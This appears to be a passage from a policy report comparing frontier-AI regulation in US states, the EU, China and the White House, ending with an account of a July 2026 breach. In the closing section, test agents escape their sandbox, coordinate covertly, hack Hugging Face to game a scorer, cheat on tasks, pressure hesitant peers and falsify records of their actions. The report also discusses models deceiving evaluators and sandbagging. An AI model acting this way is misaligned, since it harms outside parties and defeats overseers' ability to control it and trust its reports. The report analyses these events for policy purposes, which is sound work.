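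The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the law by replacing the original text with one very close to SB 53, including the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same clause on deceptive models. It dropped the ban on unreasonable risk, but it improved on SB 53 in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the period starts when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so they can't gain time by delaying their conclusions. They have to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and developers will pay for it. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with the office, although the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

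Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year, a requirement that no other state had adopted, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

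| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
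| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* says that the auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the developer, checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. A company with a poor framework could therefore receive an excellent report. Audits should still make it harder for a company to ignore its promises, and an auditor who reads the company's test records may notice things that an attorney general would not.

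California took up audits again in 2026, in SB 813 and AB 1405. As first drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence would encourage more developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

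These states can influence developers everywhere, because few companies would make a separate model for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws form a de facto national standard. Congress could still override them. All three also let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's in some cases. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois allows it more broadly, but only if the federal rule also matches the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits.

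### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must run evaluations and adversarial tests on the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

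These duties are general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains, the Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it obeys the Act. A company that does not sign must show this in some other way.

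Signatories to the Code must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must divide dangerous capabilities into tiers, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest. This could give officials some warning, and California has no similar requirement. The deadlines for reporting incidents are also shorter than California's. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious breaches of cybersecurity. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

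The Code covers loss of control in much more depth than the American laws do. It describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and evasion of oversight among the possible causes. Signatories must use the best available methods to reduce the risk that a model will deceive its evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. Before releasing a model, they must explain to the EU's AI Office why its risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

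This is a good rule, and probably the closest any of these governments has come to addressing the problem Habryka raised. Because it refers to the best available methods instead of listing particular tests, it should become stricter as research improves. But if AISI's directors are right that no current technique is reliable enough for much more capable systems, a company could follow the Code fully and still release a deceptive model. The Code also usually requires outside evaluators, though a company may do without them if it cannot find any who are qualified.

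OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to this report. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but the Commission has to judge Meta's own methods instead of comparing them with the Code.

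The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. These are roughly the powers that the British business committee wanted for a new regulator. Four months is too short to tell how readily the Commission will use them.

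The EU's Omnibus law of 2026 postponed some of the AI Act's duties, but not those on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the ones aimed at catastrophe. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, to December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products to August 2028. The law is sometimes described as a retreat from the Act, and the delay is substantial for people who worry about discrimination.

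A more serious limitation is that the Act governs models on the European market and mostly excludes research and testing before release. The Code narrows this gap by asking signatories to assess a model while they are still developing it for release. But the Commission would have a weaker case against a company whose agents escaped during tests of a model it never meant to sell. California's law is better on this point because it explicitly covers internal use, though it does little to enforce the duty.

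### China

China already requires an official check before release, which the British committee could only recommend. Under rules issued in 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A company that fails can't lawfully offer its service to the Chinese public.

The assessment mainly concerns the content of the model's output. Providers must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard published in April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, covering content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. Zhang and colleagues, who favour stronger rules on catastrophic risk, acknowledge that China's binding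 measures deal mostly with content and ordinary security.

Controlling content is a different task from preventing a catastrophe. Officials can judge whether an answer is politically acceptable by reading it, without knowing why the model gave it. To judge whether a model would escape human control, they have to infer how it would behave in a situation that has not arisen, possibly from tests that it recognises as tests.

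The two tasks also differ in how much failure is acceptable. An earlier version of the Chinese standard, from 2024, required acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. That may be workable for offensive remarks, because a censor can delete the other 10%, but it would be a very poor standard for preventing attacks on power stations.

In its official statements, China does take catastrophic AI risk seriously. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Two months earlier, the government had listed AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities have real catastrophes in mind. They may be right, but one entry in a list is weak evidence. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so the entry could refer to anything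 from a model escaping human control to a data leak.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework more clearly covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A government standards committee called TC260 and the national cybersecurity response team published it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025, adding "prevent loss of control" as a principle. The framework is only guidance, so nobody can punish a company for ignoring it. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies are also advisory. They sort incidents by severity and divide the response into preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which would help against a model that misbehaves openly.

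In practice, Chinese developers handle the risk of losing control of AI much as American ones did before SB 53. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety before release, and five more signed an updated version the following July. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that trigger more oversight and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

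China's main legal change of 2026 was a revision of its Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January and added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. The revision gives regulators firmer grounds for stricter rules later, but does not itself require a test for loss of control.

Zhang and colleagues want China to require evaluations for catastrophic risk and published safety policies like those in California and Europe. This should be easier for China than for Britain, because China already has the registry, the assessors and the power to refuse. It could add tests to the assessment without creating a new institution. But the 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so Chinese officials would still miss an escape during development.

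### What the critics say

Critics often complain that the American laws mostly write down what companies had already promised. The California Legislature came close to admitting this when it found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting. If the aim was to make the leading companies safer, requiring them to continue what they were doing is a modest achievement.

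SB 53 still has some value. It also covers companies that never promised anything, and it prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It requires companies to give the state information about internal use that they had no duty to provide before. A later legislature can tighten an existing law more easily than it can pass a first one, and Illinois did something similar when it based its law on California's and added audits.

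Critics on the other side say these laws burden useful work to prevent dangers nobody has demonstrated. This was a fair criticism of SB 1047, which could have exposed a developer to large penalties because of a disputed forecast. It is much weaker against SB 53, because a company that already publishes a safety report with each model can use that report to comply, and small developers are exempt from most of the duties. The European rules are more expensive, and a developer that has to comply with EU law and the laws of three American states may have its safety staff doing paperwork instead of tests, which would be a bad outcome even for someone who thinks the danger is real.

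The two complaints are partly about the same trade-off. In California and New York, lawmakers got bills signed by removing the provisions that could have stopped a release, much as Idaho's legislators had done with their bill on court software. The transparency requirements were acceptable because they imposed little burden. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can call this a sensible compromise, but someone who thinks it is likely will see a law that informs the public about the danger without reducing it much.

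For Barnett's forecast to come true, the United States would need sensible rules for uncovering deception, not only transparency. The closest American provisions, both in state law, are the clause on reporting a deceptive model and the duty to describe how a company manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Neither requires any of the methods on his list. The European Code requires companies to guard against deception during tests but lets them choose the method.

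A state could close part of the gap by requiring several methods of detecting deception and data on how often each one works. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. New York's office could propose such a requirement, because from 2028 its annual report must include any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act.

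## The White House from Biden's order to the 2026 accord

While the states were writing these laws, Congress passed no equivalent, so federal policy on frontier models came mostly from presidents. A president can set policy within days, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages directed government agencies on matters such as jobs, privacy and discrimination, but a short part set requirements for developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold California later used, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the measures protecting the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until officials had written guidance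 on testing, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could help someone acquire biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

The order counted a model as dangerous if it might evade human control through deception. Habryka raised the same worry with Barnett at about the same time. But like SB 53, the order was limited because a company could report only the deception it had detected.

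Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the country's defence needs. He could use it to compel reports without asking Congress, but not to stop a release. Critics thought he was stretching a law about military supplies. The agencies worked quickly, and in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) the White House reported that they had finished everything due in the first nine months on time.

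Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The measures that survived were mostly voluntary. The American testing institute, now called CAISI, remained. In 2024 it had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not make the testing transparent to the public.

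The repeal counts against Barnett's forecast that rules would become stricter as models became more capable. Trump dropped a binding rule while models were improving quickly. He was keeping an election promise and had no new evidence that the models were safer.

### Two attempts to stop the states

With Biden's order gone, the states were the main source of binding rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

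Fewer senators had opposed the moratorium from the start than the margin suggests. Once it was clearly going to fail, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove it. The vote is also poor evidence of concern about catastrophe, because many opponents were defending laws that protect children online or stop companies from copying musicians' voices. It does show that preemption (a federal law or policy that overrides state laws) was hard to win support for when there was no federal law to replace the state ones.

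Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state's law, so he used the order to set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, makes the best case for a single national policy in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025). He objects that California's legislators are in effect governing 300 million Americans who never consented to their laws. He also thinks developers learn to make AI safer by experimenting, so the law should tolerate errors that are "small and diverse".

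The first point is strong, because Texans did not elect the California legislators who wrote SB 53. The second is good advice about ordinary mistakes, but it assumes that the errors will stay small, and people worried about catastrophe doubt that.

Trump's order did not stop the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its law the following May.

### Executive Order 14409

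Trump signed a very different order on 2 June 2026, without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no model or incident as its cause, but its subject and timing suggest that officials were reacting to AI's sudden improvement at hacking. Two months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

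Much of the order is about defence. It gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the government's computers and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could share the software flaws that AI finds, check them and decide which to fix first. These measures are useful against any attacker, much like the advice Britain's NCSC gave in December.

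Under the rest of the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

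Trump's order only invites developers to cooperate, whereas Biden's required them to report, so PPC Land goes too far in describing the new order as bringing American policy full circle. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse.

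Another gap is that the NSA's tests measure only how well a model can hack. The order would not cover a model that is good at deceiving its developer but mediocre at hacking, and it might not cover one that deliberately did badly on the tests. The order's section on crime tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. It has little bearing on incidents like those of July, when AI agents attacked outsiders without being told to.

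The administration has been stricter about the models it uses itself. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires any system the security agencies adopt to be robust, steerable and controllable. The public has a similar interest in whether models are controllable, but developers have no federal duty to show that they are.

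The order creates no mandatory licensing power, but it does not rule out that the government already has one. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the voluntary scheme with the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model that showed advanced hacking ability, and suggests that Congress examine how such decisions affect companies' compliance. A developer therefore needs no permission to release a model, but it cannot be sure that the government won't intervene afterwards.

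### From "hoax" to accord

Trump's "hoax" remark came in mid-September. Axios reported that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its terms. Each company promised to take four steps:

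- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole arrangement

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei described it as only a start, while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, which is compatible with both views.

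| | Biden's order, 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Report training and test results | Nothing; they may offer access | Nothing by law; they promise controls and audits |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Those the NSA finds advanced at hacking | The signatories' frontier models |
| Who sees the evidence | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies | The company's auditor and board |
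| Models that evade control | Part of the definition | Not mentioned | Covered if they enter systems in unintended ways |
| Power to block a release | No | No | No |

The accord's scope is better than the June order's. It covers how models behave as well as what they can do, and it applies during training, before any release. The promise about unintended hacking matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, so the signatories were evidently aware of that incident.

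The audit is the accord's weak part. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are working as the company intended, which is also the main weakness of the Illinois law. Unlike under the accord, however, a company that skipped the audit in Illinois would be breaking the law.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. This will probably cause confusion, because campaigners use "superintelligence" in its older, much narrower sense, and a federal official may mistake a proposal to ban it for a proposal to ban chatbots.

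### The task force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the group will review how agencies find out about AI-related hacks and other failures, and will report within 120 days on what role the government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have.

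The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in mid-October. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic brings loss of control into the administration's work, which is encouraging because the president had just called the danger a hoax. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the group also told AI companies to report incidents and said it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. It is unclear what the group could do to a company that did not report an incident.

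On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By the end of December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By the end of January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet.

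Nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable. Hiring an auditor takes time, and a deadline is better than none. But the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls, and the auditors could end up checking compliance with weak standards.

### The case for leaving developers alone

One of the administration's two main arguments is about China. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind adds to the dangers from America's adversaries, including dangers nobody has identified yet.

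If American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, American officials would have no way to test the leading models before release. Hospitals and banks might have to defend themselves against attackers with better models than their own. The United States would also have less to offer in a negotiation. By contrast, a country that is a year ahead can spend six months making its models safer and still be in front.

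The argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If AISI's directors are right that nobody has reliable safety techniques for much more capable systems, the first country to build one will also be the first to risk losing control of it. A lead helps with that problem only if somebody uses it to slow down, and neither the June order nor the accord calls for any company to delay anything.

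The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is entirely possible the Chinese government is already stealing American models, though he doesn't prove it. If it is, faster American progress would help both countries, and the first thing to regulate would be security at the companies.

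More importantly, the argument is about pausing, and most of the rules the administration has resisted would not pause anything. Biden's reporting duty did not prevent anyone from training a model, and California's law doesn't either. To justify rejecting such rules, the administration would have to show that paperwork slows American companies enough to matter, and the biggest of them have just promised to hire auditors anyway.

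The other argument is that existing law is enough. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton pointed to consumer protection, product liability and the Justice Department. These cover many harms. A company that sells a defective model can already be sued, and a criminal who uses a model to steal money can be prosecuted for theft. But they work mainly after the damage is done, so they are open to Wiener's objection that lawsuits do little to deter a global catastrophe.

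Clayton compared AI with aviation, where he said America had promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison is a good one, but it supports his opponents, because American law requires the government to certify an airliner's design before passengers fly in it. The June order does not authorise that kind of approval for AI. His other example, the SEC, generally makes companies register their shares and publish audited accounts before selling the shares to the public. Aviation and the securities industry both grew very large under mandatory rules. If the task force followed these examples, it would recommend something close to what the British business committee wants.

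### Chips for China

If staying ahead of China were the administration's overriding aim, it would be careful about selling China the means to catch up, but its record on such sales is mixed.

In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is powerful but not Nvidia's newest chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. About a quarter of those chips were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

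No approved chip had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, so the sales have probably done little for Chinese AI so far. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. That same week, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

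Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers, helping those chipmakers catch up with Nvidia. They may be right, but they are accepting some risk to the American lead in return for a commercial advantage, and the administration won't accept a similar risk in return for safety rules. Anyone who thinks a few reports to the Commerce Department could lose America its lead should worry far more about the sale of 880,000 chips.

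### Talking to Beijing

Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping are also some evidence against the idea that rivalry rules out restraint. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's new name for AI.

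The channel could be valuable if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems without anyone having ordered it, a case described in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The government whose companies built the agents would need a quick way to tell the other that it was not attacking. For that to work, the two sides have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which an investor quoted in the article called the real questions.

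The next exchange was due by the end of November, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

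VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. An unwritten agreement is easier to deny. The word "involved" could also mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button when the computer recommends it.

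Xi and Trump also described the wider problem differently. China's state-run Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi wanted the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, though he added that "we have to be careful".

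Xi gave up nothing by making his statement, and a Brookings Institution scholar quoted by The Straits Times thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Still, the administration's main reason for avoiding strict rules is that China would not follow them, so it has a strong reason to find out what China would accept. So far the talks resemble the first agreements after Chernobyl, which covered notification but not safety.

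### How much depends on the president

In January 2025, Trump ended within a day the federal duty of developers to report on their most powerful models, which shows how much one officeholder can matter. State laws were much harder for him to remove, because no president controls them and the Senate would not help. His own policies are as fragile as Biden's, since his successor could cancel the June order and dissolve the task force on the first day.

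Changes in the models, and what the models had done, also shaped the president's policy. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 but created a voluntary review in 2026, and within weeks of dismissing the danger, he signed an accord about it. This is the strongest evidence for Barnett in the American case, because a government with no sympathy for AI safety became more involved as AI became more capable. But it took the easy step of asking companies for promises, which is what the fire-alarm argument would predict.

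Replacing a sceptical president with a worried one might also achieve less than people hope. Biden took the risk seriously but left no federal law on it. Britain has no such law either, although successive governments have said they take the risk seriously.

The president matters most in deciding how to use discretion. Trump's administration made Anthropic suspend a model and asked two companies to keep new models from British testers. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and that Trump and Vance pressed the company's directors to bring him back. The White House clearly has a lot of influence over these companies, but it has no rule for when to use it against a dangerous model, so whether it acts depends on whether the president recognises the danger.

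The president can also make a law much harder to pass. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will have at least 56 senators and 259 representatives. If the president were willing to sign a bill that all of them supported, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. If Trump vetoed it, they would need eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

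## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the response of Congress

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. There were no reports of injuries, and OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot". Writers on AI risk had argued for years about whether governments would heed such a warning. This one came in the country with the most power over frontier developers, and it gave Congress a good reason to seek the Republican votes that a bill would need to survive a presidential veto. Congress had more than four months to respond before December.

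### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both restrictions.

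Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

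The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

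Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. When another hesitated, a fellow agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had two months of warning. On 12 May, during training, an agent left the first note for other agents, and on 26 May another agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI's security staff blocked one route, rebuilt the service and wiped the agents' message board. The leaders of that response did not know what the board was. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

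OpenAI made the same mistake as the donotreply.com companies. It repaired an outage without asking why its agents had caused it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on the 19th, and the company linked the attack to its agents on the 20th, about a week after the main intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident".

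MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. AISI's test agents targeted outside parties the same month. OpenAI's lapses were serious, but several careful organisations had similar problems within a few months, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's fault.

Most of what Congress knows about OpenAI's lapses comes from OpenAI. The company chose the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their brief also didn't include assessing the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important without the report noting it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth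 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to deter companies from inviting outsiders. METR and Redwood are capable and their report is candid, but it is a poor substitute for an investigation that the company cannot refuse.

### What kind of warning it was

A sceptic could say that OpenAI told its agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and contained them poorly. On this view, the breach shows careless engineering and has little to do with AI escaping human control.

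The sceptic is right that better containment would have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed what the agents had learned. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some of them had noted that they probably shouldn't. OpenAI itself blames more than weak containment, listing cheating for reward, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication and a tendency of agents to adopt one another's goals. It also found that some of this behaviour had become more common during training, which had rewarded it.

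The breach is weaker evidence about Habryka's worry that a model might behave well under observation because it has hidden aims. The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions to fool a scoring program, and METR found successful fakes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

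This still matters for audit rules because auditors depend heavily on records of what a model did, and these agents had started to work out how to change such records. They did not manage to alter the original transcripts during the week that METR and Redwood studied, but a more capable model might.

Another investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The next serious failure could be much harder to notice than the one in July, when the agents caused an outage, attacked a company that was watching its servers and left tens of thousands of messages behind.

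### From the disclosure to the recess

Congress seemed to react quickly. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of both parties introduced two bills on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In the press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that week's breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

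But the FRONTIER Act was not a response to the breach. It grew out of the safety provisions in a 269-page draft of a wider AI law, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had published on 4 June. Like Kefauver's drug bill in 1962, it already existed when the scandal broke.

In a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August for immediate public hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. As The Next Web pointed out, Democrats are the minority party and cannot call a hearing or compel a witness. Johnson could, but he favoured a "light touch". In June he had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress that month to fund AI testing instead of requiring companies to get their models approved.

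The pressure grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The same week, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach.

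On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development, to allow more time for safety measures and independent evaluation. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed. Johnson said the next day that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Trump made his "hoax" remark the day after that.

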